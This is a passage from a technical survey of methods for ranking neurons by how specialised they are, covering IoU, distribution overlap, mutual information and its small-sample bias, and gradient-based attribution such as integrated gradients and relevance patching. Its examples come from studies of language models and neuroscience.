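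Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a reason to prefer IoU and average precision when a category is rare. They judged how well labels fit a given neuron rather than ranking neurons for a given category, but the formulas are the same. In their example, a neuron is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. IoU is 1 for the label "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Precision, as Gale and colleagues define it, is the same for "pet" and "animal" because all the active images fit both labels.

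One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a neuron that responds to the whole concept. IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, passed this test and a companion test with extra labels, but the mean difference failed. Suppose a neuron gives 1 for the 10 of 1,000 inputs that carry the concept's label and 0 for the rest. If only five of the ten keep their label, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the mean difference falls only to 0.995, because the five unlabelled responses are averaged with 990 zeros. The class selectivity index would fall only to 0.99 for the same reason. This averaging is also why a unit in AlexNet can respond to 100 classes and still score 0.82 on the index.

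### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* drops both the average and the cut at zero. For each neuron, it estimates the full distribution of activations in each language, $p_k(v)$, and measures how much two languages' distributions overlap:

$$O(k, k') = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

Overlap ranges from 0, for distributions with no values in common, to 1, for identical distributions. In the five-neuron table, E has an overlap of 1, C has 0.75, and B and D both have 0. D therefore ties with B, although every score based on D's two averages is 0. A would also get 0, but only because no operation happened to produce exactly the same activation as an entity. Eight prompts are far too few to estimate a distribution; the paper used 100,000 tokens per language.

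The method then splits the languages into two groups to minimise the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. It assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. A neuron qualifies if that largest overlap is below a threshold, which the researchers set at the lowest 1 per cent in their main comparison with LAPE.

The researchers compared the two methods in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. The new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons and LAPE selected 4,587. Per neuron, replacing the new method's selection worsened prediction in the intended language 4.9 times as much as replacing LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a second collection.

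A smaller selection could look better per neuron because it includes only higher-ranked neurons, so the researchers also compared selections of equal size. The ratio of damage in the intended languages to damage in the others was 4 to 8 times higher for the new method than for LAPE. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations had only about 1 per cent of the effect, so the result did not come from pushing activations unusually far.

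The gain was clearest for English. Removing the new method's English neurons did a great deal of damage, whereas removing LAPE's did no measurable damage. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the new method's English neurons had a negative average on English text. Using these neurons to switch the model's output from English to another language worked 75 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent with LAPE's neurons. LAPE's neurons were better for switching from another language to English, working 97 per cent of the time against 71.

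Chinese was an exception. Removing the new method's single-language neurons for Chinese had almost no effect, even less than removing LAPE's. The method assigned most of its Chinese neurons to a group of languages, usually Chinese and Japanese, and removing the neurons for that pair damaged both. A researcher who kept only single-language neurons would wrongly conclude that the model has almost no neurons specialised for Chinese.

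The two methods differed further when the researchers scored the product inside the gated MLP, which is the value the neuron passes on. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so LAPE has little variation between languages to measure. When the researchers both selected and altered neurons at this point, LAPE's ratio of intended to unintended damage fell from 22.8 to 3.9, and the new method's fell from 273.7 to 97.2. All of these tests used seven languages and gated models with SiLU.

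## What can mutual information find that differences miss?

Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the category of the stimulus. It can detect a relationship even when the average activation is the same for every category. Neuron D, which got zero on every score built from averages, can reach the highest possible mutual information. But the estimate depends on how the researcher groups the activations, and it is usually too high when there are few stimuli.

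### Information in bits

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair yes-or-no question. With equal numbers of operations and entities, a researcher who doesn't know a prompt's category has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. To find how much of this the activation removes, she usually divides the neuron's range into bins and computes

$$I = \sum_{c}\sum_{r} p(c,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,r)}{p(c)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(c,r)$ is the share of stimuli that belong to category $c$ and fall in bin $r$, while $p(c)$ and $p(r)$ are the overall shares of that category and that bin. If category and bin are unrelated, every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If no bin contains both categories, the information is 1 bit.

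Suppose the bins for D are below 1, 1 to 3, and above 3. The outer bins contain only operations and the middle one only entities, so D provides 1 bit of information. With just two bins, no split does better than one at 3, which mixes two operations with all four entities in the lower bin and reduces the information to 0.31 bits.

The next table gives the mutual information for all five neurons with three ways of binning. The two-bin column splits A at 9, B at 1.5, C at 0.4, D at 3 and E at 5.5. The three-bin column divides each neuron's range into equal widths, which for D gives the same groups as before. The numbers in brackets are averages over all 70 ways of reassigning the category labels to the eight prompts, which is the amount expected by chance.

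| Neuron | Two bins | Three bins | One bin per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.34 (0.27) | 1.00 (0.86) |
| B | 1.00 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.71) |
| C | 0.14 (0.14) | 0.14 (0.14) | 0.14 (0.14) |
| D | 0.31 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.27) | 1.00 (0.27) |
| E | 0 (0.13) | 0 (0.27) | 0 (0.27) |

With three bins, B and D tie for first place. C, which the class selectivity index ranked first, comes fourth.

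### Why small samples give too much information

Splitting bins can raise the measured information but never lower it. For neuron A, it rises from 0.19 bits to 0.34 and then to 1, although the neuron hasn't changed. When every value has its own bin, almost every activation belongs to a single prompt and so identifies that prompt's category. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give this as the reason researchers must bin or smooth continuous activations before measuring information.

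Even a few bins give an upward bias. A small sample rarely spreads two categories over the bins in exactly the same proportions, and the formula counts any mismatch as information. Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average bias. The largest term is

$$\frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

for $R$ bins, $S$ categories and $N$ stimuli, if every category can produce activations in every bin. With two bins, two categories and eight prompts, it is 0.09 bits, about half of A's two-bin score and two-thirds of C's. It shrinks quickly with more data. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (2026) includes recordings from auditory cortex with two kinds of sound, three bins and about 140 trials per session. For one neuron in such a session, the term would be 0.01 bits.

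The simplest correction is to subtract this term. If all neurons have the same number of bins and stimuli, the subtraction lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction matters when the researcher sets a threshold on the score or gives some neurons more bins than others.

A second correction is to shuffle the category labels many times, recompute the information after each shuffle, and subtract the average from the original score. In the table, this reduces C's score to zero, because one active prompt in eight gives 0.14 bits whichever category it belongs to. It also removes A's apparent gain from a third bin, leaving A with less than 0.08 bits with either two bins or three. Shuffles can also provide a significance test. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, the researchers subtracted the average of 100 shuffles and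 counted a cell as informative only if its original score exceeded the highest shuffled score.

But Panzeri and Treves pointed out that shuffling can remove too much. Suppose operations and entities really never share a bin in neuron B. Then any sample with four of each will give exactly 1 bit, so there is no bias to remove. Shuffling puts both categories in both bins, which creates a bias that the real data don't have. Subtracting that bias would lower B to 0.89 bits and D, which has three bins, to 0.73.

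Panzeri and Treves instead estimated how many bins each category could occupy, and used those numbers in the correction term. In simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 bins, their correction reduced the error to a few per cent with about 16 trials per stimulus, while shuffling needed roughly 100 and the uncorrected estimate needed 256. They suggested using about as many bins as there are trials per stimulus.

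*Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (2022) compared later corrections on simulated cells, using a related measure in bits per spike. The uncorrected estimate was on average 0.26 bits per spike too high, and subtracting the shuffled value made it 0.21 too low. Two newer methods came within 0.05 of the true average. Their errors for individual cells still had a standard deviation of 0.27, so removing the average bias doesn't make a ranking of cells reliable.

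Chance is a bigger problem when the network has many neurons. A neuron unrelated to the category still has a 2 in 70 chance of perfectly separating four operations from four entities if the researcher splits its activations at the median. Among the roughly 530,000 MLP neurons in the model that Zhou studied, about 15,000 would reach 1 bit by chance. With 20 prompts per category, each neuron's chance falls to about 1 in 69 billion.

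*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) shows that a high rank can mean little. Knauer and Rodner measured the mutual information between diagnostic codes in hospital records and each of 2,304 units from TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They turned a unit's rank for each code into a score called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the share of units with at least as much information about that code. They then measured the unit's selectivity for a code by dividing its surprisal for that code by its total surprisal over all codes.

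For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair of unit and code with the best combination of the two scores. Two of the four pairs were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the other pairs had a p-value of 1.00 even though its unit ranked first of all 2,304 for transport accidents, which is possible because some unit has to rank first for every code. The test may also have missed real effects, because it converts mutual information to ranks and discards its size. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this weakens the test.

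### Evidence from language models

Researchers can run a language model on far more stimuli than they can show an animal, so the choice of bins may matter less. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* repeated its selection by overlap with between 10 and 800 bins and compared each set of neurons with the set from its usual 400 bins, using the Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). The index was at least 0.996 with 50 or more bins and 0.92 with 10.

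The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information when there are two equally common categories, was one of the scale-independent measures that selected almost the same neurons as overlap. It selected 2,999 single-language neurons and overlap selected 2,972, with a Jaccard index of 0.95 between the two sets. Replacing the activations of its neurons did slightly more damage to the intended languages than replacing those of the neurons overlap selected. In this setting, a form of mutual information worked about as well as overlap but found few neurons that overlap had missed.

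### Several categories

With more than two categories, mutual information tends to rank neurons that carry a little information about many categories above neurons that identify one. If there are ten equally common classes, a neuron active for exactly one class has 0.47 bits, whereas a neuron active for five has 1 bit. The class selectivity index would reverse this ranking, giving the first neuron a score of 1 and the second 0.38.

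The choice between these measures can change a conclusion about a whole network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of units in its image classifiers but raised their mutual information with the class. The technique seems to favour units with some information about several classes.

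*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) proposed a related score for finding neurons that identify one class. For each class, it measures how much the distribution of a neuron's responses to that class differs from the distribution of its responses to all stimuli. The neuron's score is the largest of these values. The neuron that identifies one of ten classes would score 3.32 bits, and the neuron that responds to five would score 1 bit.

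### What the score leaves out

Mutual information has no sign, so, like the absolute value of t, it mixes neurons that a category activates with neurons it suppresses. Comparing the two averages afterwards separates these groups, but it can't show whether the category activates or suppresses D, because D's averages are equal.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the margin between categories. Once no bin contains activations from both categories, the score can't rise, however far apart the activations are. Many neurons could tie at 1 bit, and the researcher would need a second score to rank them.

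A neuron may also carry information that the network doesn't use, or can't easily use. An MLP neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so on average D adds the same amount for operations as for entities. A later neuron whose response increases with the amount D adds can't separate the categories by itself. The network would need at least two later neurons, one for D's high values and one for its low values. B and D have the same score, but B's information is much easier to use.

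Amjad and colleagues tested whether informative neurons mattered in small image classifiers. They sorted each neuron's output into two bins, which for ReLU networks meant active or inactive, and using more bins made little difference. When they ranked neurons from all layers together, switching off the least informative ones often did more damage than switching off random ones. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer, where they supplied general features that later layers combined. Within a single layer of the ReLU networks, more informative neurons tended to matter more. Amjad and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the score across layers.

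They also describe two cases in which a score for single neurons must fail. In the first, two identical neurons both score highly, although the network could do without either one. In the second, two neurons are informative only as a pair. Suppose each is active on half of the operations and half of the entities, but exactly one of them is active if and only if the prompt is an operation. Each neuron alone then gives 0 bits about whether the prompt is an operation or an entity, while the pair gives 1 bit.

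### Number neurons with a peak in the middle

Studies of how language models represent numbers show that a score designed to detect one shape of response can miss others. If a neuron's activations for the numbers 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, their correlation with the number is zero, even though the neuron responds most strongly to 3.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen re-examined four reported similarities between language models and brains, including neurons tuned to number. They used 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For the number test, they gave each model the prompt "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons at the number.

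They first ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number. In every model, this returned only monotonic neurons, whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows. They then fitted a quadratic curve to each neuron's activations and ranked neurons by how well the curve predicted activations for numbers left out of the fit. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if its curve peaked between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line.

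All 17 models had bell-shaped number neurons. Their share of the top 30 ranged from 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B to zero in most of the Qwen models, where they appeared only further down the list. The exact shares depend on the cutoffs, but the linear ranking would have hidden these neurons at any cutoff.

Some of these neurons might respond to particular digits rather than to the number's size. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's responses to numerals and to number words, such as "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The correlation was weaker in most Qwen models. This suggests that many of the bell-shaped neurons respond partly to size, at least outside Qwen.

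The result shows the value of a score that doesn't assume a steady rise or fall, but the study didn't rank neurons by mutual information, so it doesn't test that score. A quadratic curve still assumes a single peak or trough, so it would miss a neuron that responds to even numbers, like the remainder-based arithmetic neurons that Naganna and colleagues describe. Mutual information could find that neuron, but not if each of the 40 numbers is its own category with only one prompt. The researcher would need several prompts per number or would have to group the numbers first.

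### Do information and its rivals choose the same cells?

Neuroscientists have compared an information score directly with its rivals on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular location. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, recorded four mice as they ran through a 200-centimetre virtual corridor, over eight sessions in total. They applied four published methods to the same recordings:

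| Method | What a place cell must have | Share of all cells selected | Share also selected by Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Activity informative about location | 47.0% | – |
| Peak | An unusually high peak at one location | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| Stability | The same pattern in both halves of the session | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| Combination | A strong, repeated response over a limited stretch | 3.9% | 3.2% |

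Only 1.1 per cent of cells passed all four methods. Information and Peak overlapped on 28.7 per cent of all cells, compared with about 16 per cent expected if their selections were independent. No other pair of methods overlapped significantly more than chance.

Grijseels and colleagues conclude that Information and Peak select overlapping populations of cells, independent of those selected by Stability and Combination, but the evidence for independence is weak. About 78 per cent of the Stability cells and 82 per cent of the Combination cells were also Information cells, compared with the 47 per cent expected by chance. With only eight sessions, a real association could easily fail to reach significance.

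The Information method was also less strict than the Peak method, requiring a cell to exceed 95 per cent of its own shuffled scores rather than 99 per cent. Some of the extra Information cells may therefore come from the looser cutoff, but others could reflect a real difference between the scores. For example, a cell whose activity rises steadily along the corridor is informative about location but has no distinct place where it fires. Grijseels and colleagues recommend Peak for most studies, partly because they don't think such a cell should count as a place cell.

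## How does gradient-based attribution rank neurons?

Gradient-based attribution ranks neurons by an estimate of how much each one contributes to a chosen output, such as the probability of the correct answer, which activations alone can't show. In the table of five neurons, attribution can rank E first, although E behaves identically for operations and entities. Researchers also need to compare attributions between categories to find specialised neurons.

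### Activation times gradient

The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to set its activation to zero and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate run of the model for every neuron. Attribution estimates the results of all these runs from gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers, gives the gradients of all neurons at once.

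Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the estimate to decide which kernels they could remove from image classifiers. Let $F(h)$ be the output when the neuron's activation is $h$ and the input stays the same. If the output changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero, the total change is the slope times the distance:

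$$F(h) - F(0) \approx h\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$$

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so zeroing it should lower the output by about 2. If the output is not linear in the activation $h$, the estimate is off by $h^2/2$ times the second derivative at some point between 0 and $h$. Molchanov and colleagues ignored this error because calculating it takes a lot of computation and ReLU tends to keep it small.

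The product of a neuron's activation and its gradient doesn't depend on the activation's scale, because making the activations ten times larger makes the gradient ten times smaller. Scores can still differ in size between layers for other reasons, so Molchanov and colleagues rescaled them within each layer before ranking all layers together.

Suppose each of the five neurons has the same gradient on every prompt:

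| Neuron | Gradient | Mean attribution, operations | Mean attribution, entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| E | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

E ranks first by a wide margin and B ranks last when neurons are scored on operations alone. But the model relies on E as much for entities as for arithmetic, so subtracting the entity attributions removes E from the top and puts A first. Attribution measures how much the model uses a neuron, so measuring specialisation requires a contrast like this one.

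### Adding a contrast

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help to predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For each unfinished sentence, they kept the 5 per cent of neurons in each layer with the highest attributions. They then took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often for each part of speech. A neuron like E, which matters for every word, would pass both steps, so they used a chi-squared test to check whether each neuron appeared unusually often for some parts of speech. They kept neurons with a p-value below 0.05, a threshold that about one in twenty neurons with no real preference would also pass.

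Comparing attributions across categories can find neurons that comparing activations would miss. The gradients in the table are constant, but in a real network they change from prompt to prompt. If E's gradient were 1.0 on operations and 0 on entities, its attribution difference would rise to 5.0. E's contribution would then be specialised for operations, even though its activations are the same for both categories.

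Researchers can also build the contrast into each attribution by replacing zero with the neuron's activation $h'$ on a matched prompt:

$$(h - h')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$$

With a pair of prompts, gradient-based attribution estimates how the model's output would change if a neuron on one prompt had the activation it has on the other. Arora and colleagues paired "The parents" with "The parent" to study verb agreement. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the model relies on it.

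The result depends on how the researcher averages over pairs. If she pairs each operation in the table with the entity of the same number and averages the signed attributions, she gets the differences above. If she takes absolute values first, D ranks first with 1.0, followed by A with 0.7, and E still scores zero. D's activation differs by 2 within every pair, but these differences cancel in the signed average.

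However, absolute values are only reliable when the pairs are well matched. Pairing operation 1 with entity 2, operation 2 with entity 3 and so on would raise E's score from 0 to 1.0, the same as D's. "12 + 7 =" has no natural partner among sentences about people, so this kind of score suits grammatical contrasts better than comparisons of operations with entities.

### Which output to differentiate

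Attribution also depends on which quantity $F$ researchers differentiate. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. $F$ can be the correct token's logit, its probability, the logarithm of its probability, or the difference between two tokens' logits.

The log probability can distort a comparison between categories. If the correct token has probability $p$, its log probability increases at a rate of $1 - p$ with respect to its own logit. Suppose $p$ is 0.999 for sums and 0.5 for birthplaces, so the rates are 0.001 and 0.5. A neuron that adds the same amount to the correct token's logit in both cases, and nothing to the other logits, would have an attribution 500 times larger for entities, and subtraction would make it look like an entity neuron.

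Using the probability itself instead of its logarithm multiplies each gradient by $p$. On one prompt, this leaves the ranking unchanged, but over several prompts it gives less weight to those where the model gives the correct answer a low probability. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a similar choice changed which neurons ranked highest in Llama-7B. The top neurons were all in layers 23 to 31 when scored by how much they raised the correct word's probability, but came from layers 17 to 31 when scored by the increase in log probability.

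A difference between logits avoids the factor of $1 - p$. Arora and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". A neuron that raises both logits equally gets no credit, but it would get credit if they had used the logit of "are" alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the result depends on the alternative token, which may be a poor choice when several continuations are plausible. In arithmetic, a neuron that favours numbers in general would score highly if the alternative to "19" were "Paris", but not if it were "18".

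### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the neuron's current activation. If the output has levelled off there (saturation), the gradient can be zero even though switching the neuron off would change the output a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example equivalent to an output that equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At an activation of 2, the gradient and therefore the attribution are zero, but setting the activation to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

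Activation times gradient can also overstate a neuron's effect. Suppose the output is zero until the activation reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. At an activation of 1.1, the output is 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1.

Averaging attributions across prompts can hide an important neuron, because positive and negative values cancel. A neuron with an attribution of 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half has a mean of zero. Molchanov and colleagues expected this to be common when $F$ is the training loss, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, and Kramár and colleagues do the same for each pair of prompts. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows whether a neuron supports or opposes the chosen answer.

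Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt, because a neuron affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose it raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. On a prompt asking Pythia-12B for Barcelona's country, this greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the ordinary estimate had missed. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

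### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts at a baseline $x'$ and runs in a straight line to the actual values $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The method also corrects the overestimate of 1.1 to 0.1.

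The baseline should represent the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues scored a network's inputs, so they used a black image for vision and replaced each word's representation with zeros for text. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applies the formula to MLP neurons, moving each activation from zero to its actual value and using the probability of the correct fact as the output.

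If only one neuron moves along the path, its integrated gradient equals the effect of zeroing it. One extra run of the model would give the same answer, so the method saves work only when many neurons move together. Their scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, but each score may not match the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3. Zeroing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. But when both rise from zero together, the first is smaller at every step, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0.

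Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output between the actual values and the baseline. Later studies of neurons often use fewer steps. Arora and colleagues and Saki Norouzi and colleagues both used 10. Few steps may be enough to rank the top neurons, but the sum check is then more important.

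Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the path in the input instead, gradually turning a black image into the real one. Their score, conductance, adds up the part of each pixel's effect on the output that passes through a given neuron along this path. The conductances of the neurons in any one layer add up to the total change in output.

### Relevance propagation

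*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers. The method starts with the output's value, called its relevance, and divides it among the neurons that feed into the output in proportion to what each supplied. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received 4 from one earlier neuron and 2 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 2 and 1. This repeats for each earlier layer, and the total relevance stays the same.

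For purely linear layers, the basic version of this rule is the same as activation times gradient, but the two methods treat nonlinear functions differently. The SiLU function, for instance, is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. At its minimum of about −0.28, its gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives no credit to anything that feeds into it. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), short for relevance patching, adapts the rules to transformers. It treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which gives $x$ credit for the full −0.28.

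Relevance patching treats attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants. In a gated MLP, activation times gradient assigns the whole product to each of its two factors, so the product is counted twice. Relevance patching assigns half to each factor.

Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Jessica". They compared the estimates with the actual effects of replacing activations with those from a matched prompt. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.006 when using ordinary gradients and 0.956 when using relevance patching. They added up the scores of all the coordinates in each MLP output, so the results don't show how accurately either method ranks single neurons.

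Using relevance patching, an improved method, Arora and colleagues reproduced verb agreement with about 200 MLP neurons. With integrated gradients, they needed more neurons to do equally well.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. This matters less when studying one network's neurons than when explaining the role of its inputs, since the neurons are part of how that network computes the function. But researchers still have to choose the propagation rules, and their choice affects the ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) discusses whether to count effects that pass through later MLPs. Leaving them out undervalues neurons that depend on later processing, while including them can credit an earlier and a later neuron for the same effect. The two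 versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

### What each method costs

The methods need very different amounts of computation. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass usually takes more computation.

| Method | Work needed to score all neurons on one prompt |
|---|---|
| Activation scores | One forward pass |
| Activation times gradient, with zero as baseline | One forward and one backward pass |
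| Gradients or relevance patching, with a matched prompt as baseline | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass for each step, and more if each layer has its own path |
| Switching off each neuron | One forward pass per neuron |

In the model that Zhou studied, even switching off one neuron at a time across all tokens would take about 530,000 forward passes per prompt. Kramár and colleagues calculated that testing each token position separately would give 2.7 billion cases for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest shortening the list with attribution, then testing the highest-ranked neurons directly. These tests can identify neurons that attribution overrates, but they can't recover neurons that it wrongly leaves off the list.

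Memory can also limit gradient-based attribution. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the backward pass ran out of memory on models with 14 billion parameters or more. The attributions don't need gradients for the model's weights, so the researchers solved the problem by not computing those gradients.

### Comparisons with activation scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores on an image classifier, using convolutional filters as units. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten highest-ranked filters under each score, one at a time. The correlation between the score and the resulting drop in the output was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They warn that this test favours activation times gradient, which estimates almost the same quantity as the test measures.

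A second test came closer to measuring specialisation. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to choose a few filters, then trained a classifier to distinguish five kinds of image using only those filters. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69 per cent for conductance, 57 per cent for activation times gradient and 47 per cent for activation, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

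Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, made a much larger comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of a million prompts, they selected the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer at the last token. They then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together in these selections, and measured the groups' coverage, the share of prompts that at least one group explains.

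A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers. Switching off the group must change the model's prediction substantially, and so must switching off nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers. Switching off the others but keeping the group must change the prediction very little. In the last two tests, the researchers left on a few neurons that rank highly for a large share of prompts. Coverage with up to 10,000 groups was:

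| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output list | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
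| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Every score with a gradient did far better than every score without one. The choice of output to differentiate made only a small difference, but dropping the activation from the product lowered coverage by more than a third.

The activation scores did slightly worse than a baseline of shuffled groups, which reached 2.91 per cent. But Shilov and colleagues made that baseline by swapping neurons between groups that activation times gradient had already found, so its neurons were not a random sample of the network. The comparison shows that large activations are a poor guide to influence, but it didn't test a mean difference or a t-statistic, since the activation scores were computed without subtracting a control category.

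In the language experiment in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons for Chinese and English using 32 sentences in each language. They then switched off the top neurons for one language and measured the model's prediction error on 12 new sentences in each. They counted a language's neurons as selective if switching them off increased the error significantly more on that language than on the other.

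| Ranking | Chinese neurons selective | English neurons selective |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 of 17 models | 5 of 17 models |
| Difference in activation between languages | 7 of 9 models | 7 of 9 models |

When neurons are ranked by activation times gradient, the models seem to have specialised neurons for Chinese but mostly not for English. This asymmetry disappears when they are ranked by the difference in activation, though that score was tested on only nine of the models. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to neurons that are highly active for a language but have little effect on the model's predictions.

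Another reason may be that the paper's formula for the gradient score has no term for the other language. It averages the absolute value of activation times gradient, whereas the activation score is a difference between languages. Neurons that serve both languages, as E serves both operations and entities, could therefore rank highly for English, and removing them would damage Chinese too. Ranking neurons by the difference between their English and Chinese attributions would test this explanation.

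## Do different scores select the same neurons?

Different scores often select different neurons, even from the same activations. In the five-neuron example, every neuron comes first, alone or tied, on at least one score:

| Score | Order of the neurons | Why the winner comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | A, B, C, D = E | A's two averages are furthest apart |
| Welch's t | B, A, C, D = E | B's gap is large compared with its variation |
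| Class selectivity index | C, B, A, D = E | C is silent for every entity |
| Mutual information, three bins | B = D, A, C, E | B and D identify the category of every prompt |
| Attribution for operations, no contrast | E, A, D, C, B | E combines a fairly large activation with a large gradient |

The example exaggerates the problem because each of its neurons has an unusual pattern of activity. In real networks, some pairs of scores agree closely and others barely agree.

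### Measuring agreement

The Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In the table, the rankings by mean difference and by t have a correlation of 0.89 but put different neurons first. In a large network, the correlation mostly reflects the order of neurons that rank too low to be selected.

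Researchers therefore also compare the top of each list. Overlap is the share of one selected set that also appears in another of the same size. The Jaccard index is usually lower because it divides the number of shared neurons by the total number of distinct neurons in the two sets. If two sets of 100 neurons have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 per cent but the Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33.

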